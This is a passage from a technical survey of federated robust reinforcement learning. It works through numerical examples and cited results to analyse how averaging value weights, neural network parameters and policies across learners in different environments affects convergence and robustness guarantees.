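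The server can recover the pooled fit if the learners also send their covariance matrices:

w = (Σ A_k)⁻¹ Σ A_k w_k.

This gives each learner more influence over the feature directions that its data cover well. If the matrices are equal, the result is the plain mean. With 100 features, each learner must send 5,050 extra numbers, which also reveal something about the states it visits.

The plain mean is sometimes better than the pooled fit. In a d-rectangular model with shared features, every robust update is exactly linear, so a learner with enough data recovers it however unevenly it visits the states. The plain mean then equals T̄Q, while covariance weighting gives more weight to the environments that supplied more data. For example, if a feature marks a single state-action pair, two learners' weights for it are 5 and 3, and the first learner has 90% of the records, then the plain mean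 is 4 and the covariance-weighted mean is 4.8. Covariance weighting is therefore more useful when the features are crude or the data are scarce.

With temporal-difference learning, the number of local steps, E, determines which of the two answers the merged weights are closer to. Each local step changes the weights by η·E_k[φ·(target − φ·w)]. If the learners synchronise after every step, the weights stop moving when these changes cancel out across learners, which happens at the pooled solution. With more local steps, each learner gets closer to its own fit before the merge. In the two-state example with a step size of 0.1, the weight settles at 0.60 for E = 1, 0.66 for E = 10, and 0.68 for very large E.

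Synchronised temporal-difference learning is also easier to keep stable. If every learner satisfies Tamar and colleagues' condition with the same β, each correction points towards the common solution in that learner's own norm, and the sum of the corrections points towards it in the pooled norm. The method therefore converges if the steps are small enough. Averaging complete least-squares fits is not guaranteed to converge, because each fit is a contraction in a different norm, and the average of such contractions can expand distances.

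*Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (Mangold, Berthier and Moulines, 2025) proves a related result for ordinary values. SARSA is a form of temporal-difference learning that improves the policy while evaluating it. In this version, the learners take several local steps with a fixed policy, then the server averages their weights and updates the policy. The limit solves the mean of the learners' equations, as above, even if their rewards also differ. The noise also falls in proportion to the number of learners, up to smaller terms.

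Their theorem requires that the policy change very little when the weights change. With two actions and an environment that needs at least one step to mix, the condition as printed keeps every action probability between 49.9% and 50.1%, so the guarantee is about evaluating an almost random policy. Mangold and colleagues point out that SARSA may not converge without such a condition.

Two other papers study non-robust evaluation of a fixed policy. In *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), the server averages the updates at every step, and the remaining error from differences between environments vanishes as the environments become alike. In *SCAFFLSA* (2024), each learner has its own linear system and solution, and correction terms called control variates counteract drift during local steps.

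Zhang and colleagues name the critic from Zhou and colleagues as a candidate for parameter aggregation. Even with the metric set, the penalty would not affect the policy, because learners that start from the same weights all subtract the same amount from every target.

### The largest weight in each coordinate

Zhang and colleagues' maximum operator takes the highest of the K robust updates at each state-action pair. A server that receives only weights could instead take the largest value of each weight, which is valid in the d-rectangular model. Learner k's weights after an exact update are θ + γm_k, where the i-th entry of m_k is the lowest expected next value over the ball around learner k's i-th factor. If the new environment's i-th factor lies in all K balls for every i, then the i-th entry of each m_k is a lower bound on the corresponding expectation in the new environment, and so is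 the largest i-th entry across the K learners. Because the features are non-negative, the feature-weighted sum of these largest entries is also a lower bound on the expected next value in the new environment.

This bound is at least as high as the maximum of the learners' values at each state-action pair. If two learners have weights (5, 3) and (4, 6), an action with features (½, ½) has value 4 under the first learner's weights and 5 under the second's, so the maximum is 5. Taking the larger weight for each feature gives (5, 6), and the bound is 5.5.

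The lower bound can fail with arbitrary features. Suppose the first feature is always 1 and the second is 1 in state A and −1 in state B. One learner has a robust value of 5 in both states, so its weights are (5, 0). The other has robust values of 6 in A and 0 in B, so its weights are (3, 3). Taking the larger value of each weight gives (5, 3), which assigns A a value of 8, although neither learner's bound exceeds 6.

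Poor data can cause the same failure in the d-rectangular model. If both learners have data only on the action with features (½, ½), one may fit the weights (10, 0) and the other (0, 10). Both correctly predict 5, but taking the larger value of each weight gives (10, 10), which predicts 10. The mean, (5, 5), would still predict 5. Taking the maximum therefore requires fits that recover the weights themselves, not just accurate predictions on the recorded data.

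### Neural values

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, so averaging parameters no longer averages functions. Two small networks show how badly parameter averaging can fail. Each has two hidden units with the activation relu(z) = max(z, 0).

| | Unit 1: input, output weight | Unit 2: input, output weight | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | relu(x) − relu(−x) = x |
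| Network 2 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | −relu(−x) + relu(x) = x |
| Mean of the parameters | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The networks compute the same function and differ only in the order of their hidden units, but averaging their parameters gives a network that outputs zero everywhere. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so networks that start from separate random parameters will almost never have their units in the same order by chance.

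Averaging can also fail when the units are in the same order. A single unit with input weight u and output weight v computes u·v·x for positive x and u. The pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give 3x, but their mean, (2, 2), gives 4x. If 3x were a valid lower bound on the return in a new environment, the averaged network's output could exceed the true return. Zhang and colleagues' lower-bound guarantee therefore does not automatically apply to averaged networks.

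Frequent synchronisation helps because all learners restart from the same parameters and have little time to drift apart. If the two pairs are (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9), both networks compute 3.99x and the network with the averaged parameters computes 4x. The parameters are ten times closer than before, and the error is a hundred times smaller. For smooth networks and small distances, the error of a merge grows with the square of the distance between the learners, and that distance is roughly proportional to the step size times E. Halving E cuts the error of each merge to about a quarter but doubles the number of merges, so the total error falls by about half.

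With E = 1 and plain gradient descent, the merging error disappears because, for any network, the mean of K gradient steps from the same parameters is one step on the mean of the K losses. The learners in effect train one network on all their robust targets. If the network is flexible enough, its best fit at each state-action pair is a mean of the targets, weighted by each learner's share of the visits to that pair. This mean equals T̄Q if all learners visit the pair equally often. With other weights, it is still a lower bound on the update in any environment that lies in every learner's ball.

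Optimisers such as Adam break this equivalence because each learner rescales its own gradient before the merge. Averaging gradients before the rescaling would restore it, but the learners would have to communicate at every step.

### Policies

Let J_k(θ) be the robust return of the policy over learner k's uncertainty set. If each learner takes one robust gradient step from the same θ and the server averages the results, the new parameters are

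θ + η · (1/K) Σ ∇J_k(θ).

The averaged policy thus takes a step uphill on the mean of the local robust returns. If the new environment lies in every learner's set, this mean is a lower bound on the return there. In the tabular case, Zhang and colleagues list this mean as one possible bound, but they say it cannot be optimised efficiently in a distributed setting and use the averaged operator instead.

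As with QAvg, the distinction is between the average value across environments and the value in an averaged environment. *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) calls these settings the mixture and the virtual environment, respectively, and argues for the mixture, which policy averaging optimises. A cautious designer might instead want to maximise return in the worst environment.

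These three objectives can favour three different policies. In the example below, a successful route gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. The table lists each learner's worst-case probability of success.

| Route | Worst-case success, environments 1 and 2 | Mean of local robust returns | Averaged operator | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky steps | 0.9 and 0.1 at each step | **0.41** | 0.25 | 0.01 |
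| One risky step | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.35 | **0.35** | 0.10 |
| Certain reward of 0.3 | none needed | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The averaged operator undervalues the two-step route because it averages the success probabilities separately at each step, which gives 0.5 × 0.5. But an environment that is favourable at the first step is also favourable at the second.

To raise the return in the worst environment, the server would have to follow only the gradient of the learner with the lowest robust return. The combined uncertainty set is generally not rectangular, so this search can end in the kind of local optimum that Li and Kitamura and colleagues found with two models.

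*On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025) analyses the mean objective, without robustness, for tabular softmax policies. Gradient dominance can hold for each learner but fail for the mean. The paper still proves convergence to a policy whose shortfall depends on how different the environments are. In its bound, the loss from drift relative to the progress in a round grows with the square of the step size times E, and there is no drift at E = 1.

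Labbi and colleagues also prove that the best common policy may have to randomise. Suppose a robot is in a room where only the left exit works in one environment and only the right exit works in the other. Leaving earns a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.95 for each failed attempt. Always trying the left exit earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, or 0.5 on average. Choosing at random on each attempt earns 0.95 in both. In the averaged environment, each exit works with probability 0.5 on every attempt, so always going left also appears to earn 0.95. A greedy policy from averaged value tables can therefore get permanently stuck in one of the two environments.

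The convergence theorem assumes that every learner's return has three bounded derivatives. It does not extend directly to robust returns, because they can have kinks. Wang and Zou's soft minimum removes the kinks for contamination sets, but someone would still have to verify that the derivatives are bounded.

After several local steps, the effect of a merge also depends on how the policy turns parameters into actions. PAvg averages probabilities directly. With softmax parameters, the merged probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the learners' probabilities. Suppose an obstacle is ahead, and the actions are to pass left, go straight or pass right:

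| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Learner 2 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Averaged probabilities | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Averaged softmax parameters | 34% | 32% | 34% |

Averaging the parameters makes a collision more than three times as likely, because going straight is the only action to which both learners give more than a very small probability. A more confident learner also pulls the result toward its own policy. If one learner chooses an action with probability 99.9% and the other with 40%, averaging softmax parameters gives 96%, whereas averaging probabilities gives 70%.

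A Gaussian policy draws a continuous action around a mean. If one learner steers around −1 and the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging their means and standard deviations produces a policy that steers around 0, which either learner would almost never do. Frequent synchronisation makes such disagreements rarer. These calculations assume that the outputs are linear in the parameters. In a neural policy, the hidden layers add the problems described above.

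### FedRDQN and FedRDDPG

Hwang and Hong combine robust targets and parameter averaging in neural versions of FedRQ. FedRDQN builds on DQN for discrete actions, and FedRDDPG builds on DDPG for continuous ones. Instead of a pessimistic agent, both use an expectile network D(s), which estimates the lowest value among the neighbours of the current state from recorded next states. The Q-network then learns from the target

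r + γ(1−ρ)·V(s′) + γρ·D(s).

The expectile network is trained with a squared error that weights overestimates of the sampled next value 99 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. This pulls D(s) close to the lowest values without a search. In the running example, with next-state values 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the best estimate is 0.69, while the true minimum is 0.

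The estimate is less accurate when the worst state is rare. If the probability of the state worth 0 drops to 0.01 and the middle state's probability increases to compensate, the best estimate rises to 4.0. At a probability of 0.001 it is 6.0, and the dangerous state has practically no effect. The recorded data also depend on the policy. In the discrete tasks the learner keeps only its last 1,000 transitions, so once it stops taking a dangerous action, the consequences soon disappear from the data.

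With continuous states, an expectile network can memorise its data, as a dual network can. D(s) then equals V(s′), and the target becomes the ordinary r + γV(s′). Any robustness therefore comes from the network smoothing over similar states, which the tabular theory does not describe.

Each experiment uses K = 5 learners. Their environments differ in one physical parameter, such as the length of a pole, which varies by up to 50% from its normal value. Every E = 100 steps, the server averages all the networks, including the slowly updated target networks and, for FedRDDPG, the policies. Hwang and Hong use five random seeds to compare this approach with DQNAvg and DDPGAvg, Jin and colleagues' neural versions of QAvg. They also add a standard correction for overestimated values to DDPGAvg.

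| Task and changed parameter | Average over environments, ordinary | Average, robust | Worst environment, ordinary | Worst, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole length | 266.9 | 428.8 | 266.5 | 428.3 |
| CartPole, cart mass | 340.8 | 500.0 | 309.4 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, force | −136.7 | −129.8 | −161.7 | −166.4 |
| Hopper, thigh | 1,038 | 2,725 | 938 | 2,086 |
| Ant, back left leg | 2,317 | 2,718 | 1,569 | 2,416 |
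| Half-Cheetah, front shin | 11,423 | 11,618 | 11,296 | 11,518 |

The robust versions have a higher average in all 16 tests and a higher worst-environment score in 15. The exception is MountainCar with a varying force, where the worst score is slightly lower. Some gains, such as the one on Half-Cheetah, are much smaller than the reported spread.

Both methods average parameters in the same way, so comparing them tests the local update but not whether averaging helps. Testing that would require training the same robust learner separately in each environment, and also training one learner on the pooled data.

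The CartPole result with varying pole lengths is also hard to explain by robustness. The ordinary method scores almost the same in the worst environment as on average, so the differences between the environments hardly affect it. It learned a policy that is mediocre in all of them. The robust target may have made training more stable.

The FedRQ theorem does not apply to these tasks, even if one ignores the networks. In CartPole, each of the two actions leads to one next state, which depends on the pole length. The five environments therefore lack the shared neighbours that the theorem requires, and no radius below 1 includes them all.

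### Other ways to combine learners

Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, keep parameter averaging but change the weights. They argue that a learner in an easy environment soon stops improving, and that equal weighting then dilutes the contributions of learners that can still improve. Weighting by return dilutes them further, because returns are highest in easy environments.

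In each round, their method, FedDIA, works as follows:

1. Every learner tests the shared policy in its own environment, trains it locally, and tests it again.
2. The server rescales the improvements to a range from 0 to 1, counting negative ones as zero. It also turns the first test scores into difficulties from 0 (highest score) to 1 (lowest).
3. Each learner's score is improvement × (1 + difficulty), and its weight is proportional to the exponential of that score.

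With eight learners, the weight of a learner that has stopped improving can drop from 12.5% to as little as 1.9%. FedDIA averages only the policies and keeps the critics local.

The test task is robot navigation with distance sensors. Four of the eight learners train in an empty arena, two among random obstacles and two in a fixed grid of pillars. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The first column covers the three training arenas and two new ones.

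| Method | Five arenas | New warehouse | New living space | Five arenas, one faulty robot in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.7% | 49.4% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Weights by return | 57.9% | 36.1% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
| FedDIA | 75.5% | 61.6% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| One learner alone, random obstacles | 68.8% | 38.3% | 37.1% | not tested |

The last row is a rare direct test of averaging. A single learner trained with varied obstacles performs as well as averaging with equal weights in the five arenas, but much worse in the warehouse and living space. Combining learners therefore helps most with unfamiliar layouts.

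FedDIA's lead of 6.8 points in the five arenas is only about two standard errors. The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weaker still. When Tun and colleagues changed the bonus's strength in a smaller experiment, success rates varied between 22% and 37% without a clear pattern. Once all learners have nearly stopped improving, random differences between test scores can also determine the weights, because the server rescales improvements in every round.

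FedDIA contains no uncertainty set, and its changing weights do not correspond to a fixed objective. It gives more weight to difficult environments, which moves it towards the worst-environment objective, but only while the learners there are improving. If the hardest environment requires a different policy from all the others and its learner is not improving, FedDIA gives that learner little weight.

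*Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) addresses how averaging can also hide the risk of low returns. Its critics predict the quantiles of the return instead of only its mean. Suppose one learner's critic predicts a return of 0 in the worst 10% of cases and 10 otherwise, while a second learner's critic always predicts 10. Averaging the quantiles raises the first learner's worst predicted return from 0 to 5, so the averaged critic understates the risk in that learner's environment.

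In their method, each learner keeps its own policy and sends only its critic to the server. The learner also stores its recent critics and combines their predicted distributions into a Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest total transport distance to all of them. Critics that predict worse outcomes in the lower tail get more weight. After the server takes a plain average of the learners' critics, each learner limits how far its next update can move from the barycentre.

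The results come from 30 runs each, in a gridworld with six learners and a driving task with five:

| Method | Gridworld return | Gridworld catastrophes | Driving return | Driving accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 483 | 3.2% | 23.2 | 81% |
| Averaged critics | 555 | 2.4% | 27.8 | 74% |
| Averaged critics, policy also penalises bad outcomes | 545 | 2.0% | 30.2 | 68% |
| The same, with the local reference | 436 | 1.7% | 31.2 | 65% |

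The first two rows isolate the effect of averaging critics, which improves both return and safety. In the gridworld, the local reference makes catastrophes rarer but lowers the return by a fifth. In the driving task, it adds little benefit, reducing accidents by about one and a half standard errors. Millard and colleagues prove only that the critic stays close to its reference, and note that they have no convergence guarantee for critic and policy together.

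Pereira and Amini (2025), in *Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters*, combine network parameters by taking their barycentre instead of their mean. They first flatten each weight matrix into a list and rescale it to resemble a probability distribution. On CartPole with different pole lengths, the combined network balanced the pole for longer early in training than one produced by plain averaging. Plain averaging caught up after about 450 episodes, and both methods eventually reached the maximum. The barycentre takes longer to compute than the mean.

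The barycentre does not solve the problem of swapped hidden units, because it treats a weight's position in the list as a location. Reordering the units changes the result even though the network computes the same function. Pereira and Amini mention earlier work that matched the hidden units of different networks before averaging them, which addresses the problem more directly.

An older alternative, *FedFormer* (Hebert, Golab and colleagues, 2023), avoids merging parameters. Each learner receives frozen copies of part of the others' critics and learns how much attention to give their outputs, so the order of hidden units inside those copies no longer matters. On simulated robot-arm tasks, FedFormer's final return was 2.4 times that of plain averaging with 10 learners and 3.8 times with 15. But every learner ends up with its own critic and policy, and has to download a network from each of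 the others.

Jin and colleagues propose a compromise for DQNAvg and DDPGAvg in which the learners average most of the network, but each keeps a small private vector that describes its environment. In a new environment, a learner only has to learn this vector, but it needs some data from that environment to do so. Zhang and colleagues want a policy that works before any such data exist.
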